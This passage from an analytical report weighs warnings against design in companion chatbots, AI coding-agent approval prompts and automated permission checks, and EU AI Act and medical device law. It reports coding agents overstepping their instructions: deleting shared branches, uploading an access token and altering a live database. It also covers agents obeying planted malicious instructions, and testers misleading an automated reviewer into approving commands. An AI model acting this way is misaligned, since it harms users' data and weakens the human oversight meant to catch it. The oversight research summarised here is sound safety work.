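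These changes show that companion chatbots can be redesigned. Character.AI removed its main feature for one group of users and kept operating. Redesign is harder for adults because many customers want a warm, attentive chatbot, as with the reclining car seat, which manufacturers left unchanged. But companies could tone down particular features without removing the companionship. JCOTS describes chatbots that respond to a goodbye with guilt or simulated distress, such as "I'll miss you", and a break reminder makes little sense in a product that does this.

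Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the companies' measures work. JCOTS notes that companies disclose little about their safeguards and often change them. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, still rates the major companies' chatbots as a high or unacceptable risk.

### The argument that reminders backfire

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, object to the assumption behind the "not human" notice laws, which is that people grow attached because they forget what they are talking to. In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, they argue that if users already know, reminding them will not prevent attachment and could hurt people who have nobody else.

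Their strongest evidence comes from several studies that found that people in relationships with chatbots understand that the chatbot is not human and form strong attachments anyway. One is the pair's own research on Replika, which its maker openly advertises as an AI. Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that users had formed lasting friendships and romances while fully aware that Replika was an AI. These studies mostly describe people who chose a companion product, so they are weaker evidence about children or people who are already losing touch with reality.

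In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo concludes that reminding people a chatbot is not human could make them more dependent on it and lead them to reveal more private information. People may confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or gossip at school, and decades of research show that confiding in someone strengthens emotional closeness.

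That conclusion is an inference, and it is hard to reconcile with the first part of the argument. If users already know the chatbot is not human, a notice gives them no new reason to confide in it. It could still affect them by reminding them of that fact, as a product label can help people who already know of the hazard. But the reminder could make users more guarded just as easily as more open, and only an experiment could show which happens more often.

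The researchers also worry that reminders could distress users. Some users draw comfort from a companion and are sad that it is artificial, which other researchers call a "bittersweet paradox". In the Replika study, some people described feeling suicidal after their chatbot behaved so erratically that it broke the illusion. This is good evidence that sudden changes in a companion can hurt people who depend on it. A short, scheduled notice is much milder, and users can learn to expect it, so it may not cause the same harm.

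The most serious claim is that a reminder could lead a vulnerable person to consider suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. UWM News' *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* (2026) quotes Campos-Castillo as saying that a young person who died had expressed a wish to do this in a final message. Two teenagers who died had also repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that outside stress and mental health problems could have driven both the chatbot use and the interest in shifting. These deaths show that the idea of joining a chatbot can occur to someone in crisis, but not that a reminder prompted it.

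Neither researcher wants chatbots to pretend to be human. Laestadius would ban them from lying about what they are, and supports other guardrails. Both want research on how to word reminders and when to pause them. Reminders sent on a three-hour timer appear regardless of what the user is discussing. A notice may be harmless during a light conversation about films, but it could be cruel to someone who has just written that nobody else cares about them.

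Laestadius also points out that people can know a chatbot is not human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". New York's notice that the companion is not human does not address that belief. A statement that the companion cannot feel emotion would address it directly, but would probably hurt attached users more.

### The case for requiring them anyway

A legislator could accept most of this and still vote for reminders. They cost little, and an operator can add them within weeks. If even a few users are confused about what they are talking to, a notice might help them while barely inconveniencing everyone else. Some confusion is likely, since companion chatbots sometimes claim to be sentient. In one survey, 13- and 14-year-olds were also more inclined than older teenagers to trust what chatbots told them. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers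 to include such notices.

Reminders do little harm only if the argument that they backfire is wrong or the harm is very rare. Suppose a reminder corrects a misunderstanding for 1 user in 100 and seriously distresses 1 in 10,000. Among a million users, it would help 10,000 and harm 100. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much each outcome matters, and it probably isn't if some of those 100 become suicidal. Both rates are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones.

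JCOTS argues more broadly that governments should act before the evidence is conclusive. With social media, they waited for conclusive evidence while companies' voluntary measures largely failed, and the evidence is still disputed. JCOTS recommends passing laws now, requiring companies to disclose data, and reviewing the results. This is a reasonable case for legislating on chatbots, but not for favouring reminders over other measures. JCOTS itself recommends pairing break reminders with an easy exit from every conversation and a default model that flatters less.

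The break reminder is easier to defend than the identity notice. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo object to telling people that their companion is not human, but a message such as "You have been chatting for three hours" doesn't have to mention what the chatbot is. It could also help a user who understands the technology but has lost track of time. SB 243 puts both messages in one notification, so a user who would benefit from the break reminder also has to see the identity notice.

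### What tests of similar messages found

In February 2026 Campos-Castillo said there was no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. In the closest experiment, by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues on flattering chatbots, a banner disclosing only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. This fits the view that people already know they are talking to an AI. It also gives no sign that a notice upsets ordinary users. But participants had one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

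Gambling companies have tested interruptions on a much larger scale. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) compared 400,000 online slot-machine sessions from before a pop-up message was introduced with 400,000 from afterwards. The message appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. Nine times as many players stopped at that point with the message, but they were still a very small group. In a follow-up, Auer and Griffiths (2015) tested a simple message against one that also told players how their behaviour compared with other people's and prompted them to reflect on it. The share who stopped was 0.67% with the simple message and 1.39% with the fuller one.

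Better wording roughly doubled the effect, but almost 99% of players kept playing. People who have just played 1,000 games are hard to persuade, and people three hours into a conversation may be too. Both studies compared sessions rather than following individuals for months, so they do not show whether players who stopped came back an hour later or whether the message lost its effect with repetition.

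A test on social media had a similar result. In 2024, NPR reported on internal TikTok documents revealed through a lawsuit by Kentucky. TikTok had tested a prompt that appeared by default once a teenager had used the app for 60 minutes in a day. Average daily use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes to 107.

A person might find it easier or harder to leave a simulated friend than a slot machine. But these results agree with Purmehdi's finding that labels asking people to cut down have a relatively weak effect on behaviour. Legislators should expect a break reminder that users can dismiss to end few long sessions.

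### A trial of the statutory reminder

A company could answer most of the open questions by randomly assigning users of a companion app to see no periodic message, only the "not human" notice, only the break reminder, or both. Comparing these four groups would separate the effects of the two messages that California combines. A fifth group, whose sessions paused for 15 minutes after three hours, would show how much an enforced break adds.

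The trial should last at least six months, since dependence develops slowly and people may get used to the messages. Researchers would record how soon users ended a session after a message and how soon they returned. They would also track total chatbot use, including other chatbots where possible, and use regular questionnaires to measure loneliness, dependence and distress. Before the trial, the researchers should commit to reporting results separately for isolated users, because an average could hide harm to them.

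A trial could fairly easily detect a change in behaviour. If 10% of users normally end a session within five minutes of the three-hour mark, it would need about 3,800 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%, at the usual 5% significance level. Rare harms are much harder to detect. If 1 user in 1,000 would otherwise develop suicidal thoughts during the trial, it would need about 23,500 users per group to detect a doubling of that rate. Few researchers could recruit that many people, but a large chatbot company could.

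The trial would be ethically difficult, Laestadius told Kokal, because the people who matter most are those in emotional crisis. An independent board would have to review possible harms throughout and stop the trial if necessary, as the ethics board did in the Pennsylvania study of prescribing alerts. Every group would keep the crisis protocols. Researchers would also have to run the trial where the law does not already require the notices, or vary only their wording and timing.

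Differences between state laws allow a cheaper but weaker test. New York began requiring the notices for all users in November 2025, when many states had no such rule. If an operator showed the notices only in New York, researchers could compare changes in use there with changes in neighbouring states over the same months. The comparison would fail if the operator introduced the notices everywhere at once, which is often simpler than maintaining different versions.

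Both approaches need the companies' data. Laestadius wants companies to share it with researchers and commit to publishing the findings, whatever they are. The annual reports that SB 243 requires from July 2027 will not provide this data, because operators must report how many crisis referrals they made, but not how many break reminders they showed or how many users took a break after seeing one.

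## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

Makers of AI coding agents have published some of the data that is missing for companion chatbots, including how often users approve prompts and how often they catch dangerous requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used its results to justify removing most prompts.

### Why a coding agent asks first

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools on a programmer's computer. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model reads and edits files, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next. Commands take effect immediately, so a mistake can delete data or expose a password before anyone reviews the finished code.

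Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the company's coding agent originally asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives examples of failures from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. In each case, the model did more than the user wanted while trying to help. Agents can also misjudge what a command will affect or follow malicious instructions planted in a file or web page.

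### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The figure was 97% in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work.

Many users had also loosened the prompts or switched them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. By Anthropic's count, 5% had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had one that allowed a whole programming language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. About 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

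Most requests are safe, so the approval rate alone cannot show that many users click by reflex, as Anthropic believes it does. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous request and nothing else would approve 99.9%. Users who approve 97% could be rejecting all of the dangerous requests or none of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it sees. That is a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users, even though software does not get tired of reading requests.

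The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users read some of what the agent shows them. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so we can't tell from the gap between 39% and 3% how many commands they should have refused. The loosened settings are clearer evidence that users don't think the prompts are worth their time. If nearly all requests are safe, users may be right about each prompt, but a rule that allows every Python program also allows the dangerous ones.

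Developers' accounts support Anthropic's interpretation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used various companies' agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Reviewing the code does not make up for careless approvals, because an agent that reads a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code.

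Developers who knew about the risks reported less careful review. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative, and people's reports of their own behavior may be inaccurate.

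*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made the command's effect clear. The paper attributes users' decisions to skip approval partly to unclear prompts, since people who face hundreds of unhelpful prompts tend to switch them off.

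### The experiment with planted commands

To find out whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work on code in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

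Testers stopped 143 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate language model that judges an agent's actions, and the check stopped 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic reports that the check stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the check allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
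|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a product used both the check and a person, and either could stop a command, it would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. Adding the person would have raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points, and the person would have had to answer every prompt to achieve that.

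People were also worse at catching the commands that the check missed, where their review mattered most. They caught 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands the check stopped. If people's mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Some commands were probably hard to recognise as dangerous.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The phone users in the app-store experiment also became less careful with repetition, but they started by rejecting 87% of forbidden apps. Since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early on, fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, or may not have understood the commands. Some of the later decline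 could also have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Showing fewer prompts of the same kind would probably not be enough to make people reliable reviewers. On these figures, they might at best perform as the testers did early in a session.

### How far to trust the comparison

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they had less reason to read a command than a developer who might lose a week's work. Busse and colleagues found that people paid more attention to messages when ignoring them could cost money. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how carefully some developers review commands on real projects. But even if real stakes tripled the catch rate, people would stop about 41%, less than half of what the check stopped.

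Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It built the check, commissioned the experiment and sells the product. It reports that business customers who use the check ship about 25% more pull requests (packages of proposed code changes). The commands were "clearly dangerous", which should have made them easier for both people and software to catch. The check might have scored lower on a subtler set, and it did score lower in a later independent test.

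Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and skill. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged sessions with the automated check at three times the rate of the others, serious harm would be slightly more common in that mode overall, despite the lower percentage. The comparison is consistent with the experiment's result but is only weak additional evidence for it.

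People did much better in an independent experiment with everyday tasks. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. The prompts described every action in plain language, and people who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones.

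A second group decided on only ten actions, because a model had approved the other eight, and blocked 53.9% of the same seven. Fewer prompts did not make this group stricter, although both ten and 18 are few compared with the number in a day of coding. A third group, which could set standing rules in advance, blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the assistant's requests.

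The 59.6% is not directly comparable with the testers' 13.6%. Many of Yan's participants may have wanted the travel insurance or the call to the airport that they approved, whereas no developer wants to lose a database. Participants also had more reason to stay alert, because more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were ones to question. Still, the experiment shows that people can refuse a fair share of unwanted actions when they understand the request.

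### What a command does not reveal

A command can be hard to judge from its text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command for deleting temporary files and rebuilding a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one project it removes only files that the computer can regenerate, while in another it removes the source code and its history. The approval prompt is identical in both, so even a careful reader could not tell whether to approve the command without opening that file.

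The Caper system runs a command first, then decides whether to keep the changes. It saves a snapshot of an isolated workspace, runs the command there, and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the snapshot. In a test with harmful behaviour hidden inside ordinary tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. Restoring a snapshot cannot recall data that has already left the computer, so Caper keeps the workspace disconnected from the network while the command runs.

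Sometimes the information missing from an approval prompt is what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine.

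The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests like this. Half of the requests were unsafe, and each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
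| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information in the prompt more than halved the share of unsafe approvals, though the final improvement, which came from rearranging the facts, could be due to chance. People also became slightly more likely to refuse safe requests, and they took twice as long with the best prompt as with the simplest. At 100 prompts a day, that would mean about 55 minutes of reviewing instead of 27, so such prompts are practical only if the product shows them rarely. Even these volunteers, who knew their job was to judge requests, approved a quarter of the unsafe ones.

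### Moving routine approval to software

Anthropic introduced its automated check in March 2026 as an option called auto mode. On 14 August, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. In later versions, auto mode is the usual starting mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and make most edits inside the project without review, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. The check reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead to a bad decision.

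The check first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it has flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage also let through some actions it should have blocked, which raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Usually the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had written as permission. These figures come from the March version, and the 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases.

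When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. It still asks the user directly about some actions, such as reading files outside the project for the first time. Auto mode also suspends very broad permission rules, so if a user had allowed every Python command, those commands are checked again.

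This changes what the product does, so it is no longer a warning-only fix. A blocked command does not run even if the user is away. The gain is clearest for people who had turned the prompts off, because they previously had no check. Anthropic concedes that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every command.

Asking rarely also gives people more reason to read the question. Suppose, as before, that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the check catches 83% of these and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. If a product asked users only about blocked actions, about 17% of prompts would concern a real danger, compared with 0.1% if it asked about every action. The tester experiment did not include prompts this rare and precise, so it is unknown how many dangerous commands people would catch with them.

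OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same problems with the old prompts, including a sizable minority of internal users who had allowed all commands beginning with "python". Codex normally works in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits which files and networks it can reach, and asks for approval only when it needs to go outside it. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of the denied cases and asked the user in three, so the user would have faced three interruptions instead of 720.

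Because of the sandbox, 93% of actions need no approval. The reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases of agents overstepping, close to Anthropic's 89%, but the two companies used different tests. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and that their own testers misled it into approving commands. They did not measure how people would have handled the same cases.

### When the check doesn't know the rules

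Independent researchers found much weaker results when the mistakes were less obvious. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete outdated files from a range of projects but does not mention that only the user's own files may be deleted. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files as well.

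| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The table compares results for the same recorded actions with and without a sentence stating the limits. (The shares approved in the original runs, 54% for Claude Code and 93% for Codex, differ from those in the table because a check can return different results for the same action.) More powerful models did not reliably do better. In 132 of 143 cases, the rule forbidding the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the check had no information about it.

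The percentages don't measure everyday failure rates, because the benchmark is deliberately ambiguous and Claude Code's figures rest on only 24 forbidden actions. The researchers also didn't test people on these tasks. But the results show that the 89% from Anthropic's experiment applies to commands that look dangerous in themselves, not to ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target.

When the researchers reran the 128 tasks with each product and stated the limits in the request, no agent proposed a forbidden action. One clear sentence at the start was therefore more effective than any later approval. However, the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, and real users may forget a rule or get it wrong.

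### Where a person should still decide

The best reason to keep asking people some questions is that a user who gave an ambiguous instruction usually knows what they meant. A user needs no technical knowledge to answer "This will also delete Maria's files. Continue?", and the answer supplies the fact that the check lacks. Developers seem to want this kind of question. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to pause before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Auto mode, however, encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to clarify.

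High stakes can also justify a manual review. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 changes to a company's live systems would be a serious mistake that the check misses, and that a careful review takes five minutes and catches half of them. Each review then prevents 0.0005 mistakes on average, so it is worthwhile if a mistake does more harm than losing 10,000 minutes of work, or about 167 hours. Losing a customer database could easily do that much harm, but deleting a temporary file would not. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

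The tester experiment is weak evidence against this advice. It shows that people add almost nothing when they see a long stream of routine prompts, but it didn't test what an engineer would catch in one or two reviews a week with time set aside for reading. The review also has to involve more than the same person clicking the same button, or it is likely to become another routine prompt.

Companies can already arrange this. Claude Code's users can require approval for particular commands, such as every upload to a shared code repository, while the check handles the rest. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, had started building his or her own version before auto mode existed. It approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through the company's chat system. If a second person has to approve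 an action, someone must be available for urgent cases, as with hard stops in hospitals.

Employers should be careful about letting software learn which actions no longer need approval. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their permission decisions. They found that scrutiny varied with time pressure, trust and the importance of the task. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a person may have approved later requests out of fatigue.

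## Safety rules that rank warnings below design

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to replace most approval prompts with automated checks, but for some products the law requires the maker to reduce a risk through design before relying on a warning. The European Union's AI Act and medical device rules both require this order. US vehicle recall law, by contrast, does not rank remedies, and the chatbot reminder statutes prescribe the message itself.

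### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest product rules on high-risk systems. Annex III lists one group by use, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and sorting emergency patients. The other group is AI in products that already need independent safety certification, including many medical devices. Annex III does not list general-purpose chatbots or coding agents as such, and cars come under separate vehicle rules, so Article 9 does not directly govern most of the products discussed so far.

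*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, requires the provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that developed it) to manage risks throughout the system's life. Under paragraph 2, the provider identifies the foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, estimates the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, adds any risks revealed by monitoring after sale, and adopts risk management measures. Foreseeable misuse means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A provider therefore cannot leave a risk out of its analysis just because the instructions forbid the behaviour that causes it.

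The drafting is unclear about whether providers must act on the risks of misuse. Read literally, paragraph 2 requires measures only against the risks of intended use, but paragraph 5 covers every risk identified and evaluated under paragraph 2, including misuse. The broader reading makes more sense, since otherwise a provider would have to estimate the risk of misuse and could then ignore it. Paragraph 3 limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information.

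Paragraph 5 sets the order of risk controls. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it must then add mitigation and control measures for risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it must supply information and, where appropriate, training. Both the remaining risk from each hazard and the total remaining risk must be acceptable.

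"Technically feasible" is a demanding standard. A safer design does not become infeasible because customers like the existing feature, which is what kept the reclining car seat on the market. Nor does expense make it infeasible, at least on the wording of that clause. But the final text is softer than the original proposal, which would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Paragraph 4 also mentions "an appropriate balance" in implementing the requirements, which gives a provider some room to argue about cost.

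The information in the last step goes to deployers, the organisations that use the system professionally. It must cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that create risks and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. A provider could give all of this to a hospital's management without the nurse at the front desk reading it. The hospital must follow the instructions for using the system and assign competent people to oversee it, so whether the information reaches the nurse depends largely on the hospital.

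### Making people aware of automation bias

The Act refers to overreliance as automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output.

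*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in a statute. One difficulty is that people can be aware of the bias and still rely too much on the system. The labels on flattering chatbots made people trust the chatbot less without clearly reducing its influence. A provider could put a sentence about automation bias in a training course and argue that it had met this clause. If staff who had taken the course still accepted most of the system's errors, it would be harder to argue that the provider had met the article's first paragraph, which requires effective oversight.

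### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Many were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need safety certification.

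A system already on the market by its compliance date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) This exemption favours warning-only fixes, because a provider that rebuilds an old model may bring it under the Act, while one that only adds a warning probably does not.

The amendment also allows the Commission to limit some duties, including those in Articles 9 and 14, for certified products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. Medical devices are an obvious candidate because they already have a similar rule.

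### The same order in device law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, already applies. Its Annex I sets out an "order of priority", whereas Article 9 of the AI Act only implies one. ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has a similar list. The table uses the standard's 2007 text, which was later disputed.

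| | AI Act, Article 9 | Medical Device Regulation, Annex I | ISO 14971 (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Design, as far as technically feasible | Design and manufacture, as far as possible | Inherent safety by design |
| Second | Mitigation and control, where appropriate | Protective measures, including alarms, where appropriate | Protective measures in the device or its manufacture |
| Third | Information and, where appropriate, training for deployers | Warnings and, where appropriate, training for users | Information for safety |

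In the Regulation, "as far as possible" means without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. A maker need not remove a hazard if doing so would do patients more harm than good. The Regulation also requires makers to reduce the risk of mistakes in using a device, taking into account users' knowledge, training and working conditions.

The Regulation ranks alarms above warnings, but a software pop-up that appears when a score looks doubtful could count as either, and its maker would prefer the higher category. The hospital studies suggest classifying it by its effect. Clinicians in New York accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so calling such a pop-up a protective measure would overstate how much it protects.

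### Whether a warning counts as reducing risk

A maker claims credit for a warning when it counts the warning as having reduced the risk. Suppose a device would harm 10 in every 100,000 users, its maker has set the acceptable limit at four, and a warning would prevent the harm whenever someone followed it. If the maker claims credit and assumes that 70% of users will comply, it can record a risk of three and leave the design alone. If only 30% comply, the true figure is seven. A maker that may not claim credit must still print the warning, but it has to record a risk of 10 and find another way to reduce it.

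Device makers' right to claim this credit became disputed in Europe. Companies rely on ISO 14971 because those that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In November 2010 the European Commission formally objected to several such standards, including ISO 14971, according to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2017). (Notified bodies certify devices.) In response, CEN, the European standards organisation, published a new European edition, *Medical devices* (2012). It left the standard's requirements unchanged but added annexes listing seven points on which they differed from EU law.

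The seventh point was that manufacturers "shall not attribute any additional risk reduction to the information given" to users. The reasoning was entirely legal. The directives then in force required manufacturers to inform users about residual risks. Residual risks are by definition those that remain after all protective measures, so information about them could not be a protective measure. ISO 14971 listed information as a measure, so CEN concluded that the standard and the directives conflicted.

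The annexes made it harder to stop at a warning in two other ways. The standard required manufacturers to use "one or more" of its options, but the annexes required them to use every option that would improve safety. The annexes also barred manufacturers from considering economic factors when deciding how far to reduce a risk, so they could no longer argue that a redesign was too expensive and a label would do.

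The ban on credit treated statements of remaining risk, such as "About 1 in 100 patients develops an infection", the same as instructions for preventing harm, such as "Replace the needle after each use". A statement of remaining risk may give the reader nothing to do. In Purmehdi's meta-analysis, instructions for safe use had a clear average effect on behaviour, so treating them as having no effect was too strict. But the effects varied too widely to assume that any particular warning works. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group reports that the annexes led to differing interpretations.

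Later editions dropped the ban but set no rule on how much credit to allow. The European edition of 2019 came out without annexes of this kind because settling reviewers' comments on them was taking too long, according to BSI's *Relationship between the revised risk management standard and European regulatory requirements*. An amendment then linked the standard to the new Regulation without changing the technical content, as BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* explains.

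By then the law had changed. The Medical Device Regulation lists "information for safety" among the ways to reduce risk, and puts the duty to tell users about residual risks in a separate sentence. This removes the main argument for the ban. Guidance on the standard makes the same division, according to a contents list from DIN, the German standards body, which shows separate sections on information for safety and disclosing residual risk. A maker can now argue that an instruction reduces risk, but must still justify the size of the reduction it claims.

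### A triage model that misses one group

Suppose 200,000 patients a year visit clinics where a model rates each new arrival as urgent or non-urgent. The maker discovers that the model catches 90% of heart attacks in most patients but only 60% in women under 55. It will take a year to collect better data, retrain the model and have it recertified.

The maker proposes showing the nurse an on-screen warning whenever the model rates a woman under 55 as non-urgent. The warning would say that the model may have missed a heart attack and that the patient needs an electrocardiogram (ECG). The alternatives are to withhold the model's rating for this group, so that nurses assess these women unaided, or to stop using the model for everyone.

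The figures below are invented and based on four assumptions: women under 55 make up 40,000 of the patients, 1% of patients in each group are having a heart attack, unaided nurses catch 80% of cases, and an ECG catches 90% of the cases the model missed.

| Measure for the year | Missed, women under 55 | Missed, other patients | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Warning, nurses comply 33% of the time | 112 | 160 | 272 |
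| Warning, nurses comply 80% of the time | 45 | 160 | 205 |
| No rating for women under 55 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| No model for anyone | 80 | 320 | 400 |

The warning does better than withholding the rating only if nurses comply with it more than about 56% of the time, averaged over the year. The 33% in the table is the share of patients who had an ECG after doctors overrode heart-rhythm alerts in van der Sijs's study. If the model rates 36,000 of these women as non-urgent, only 160 of the warnings, or 0.4%, would concern a missed heart attack. At ten minutes per ECG, full compliance would take 6,000 hours of staff time, or about 42 hours for each additional heart attack found.

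Even if the model cannot be retrained for a year, the maker can do more than add a warning. Withholding the rating needs only a simple rule that runs before the model. The maker could also lower the score at which the model rates a woman under 55 as urgent, which would catch more heart attacks but also cause more false alarms.

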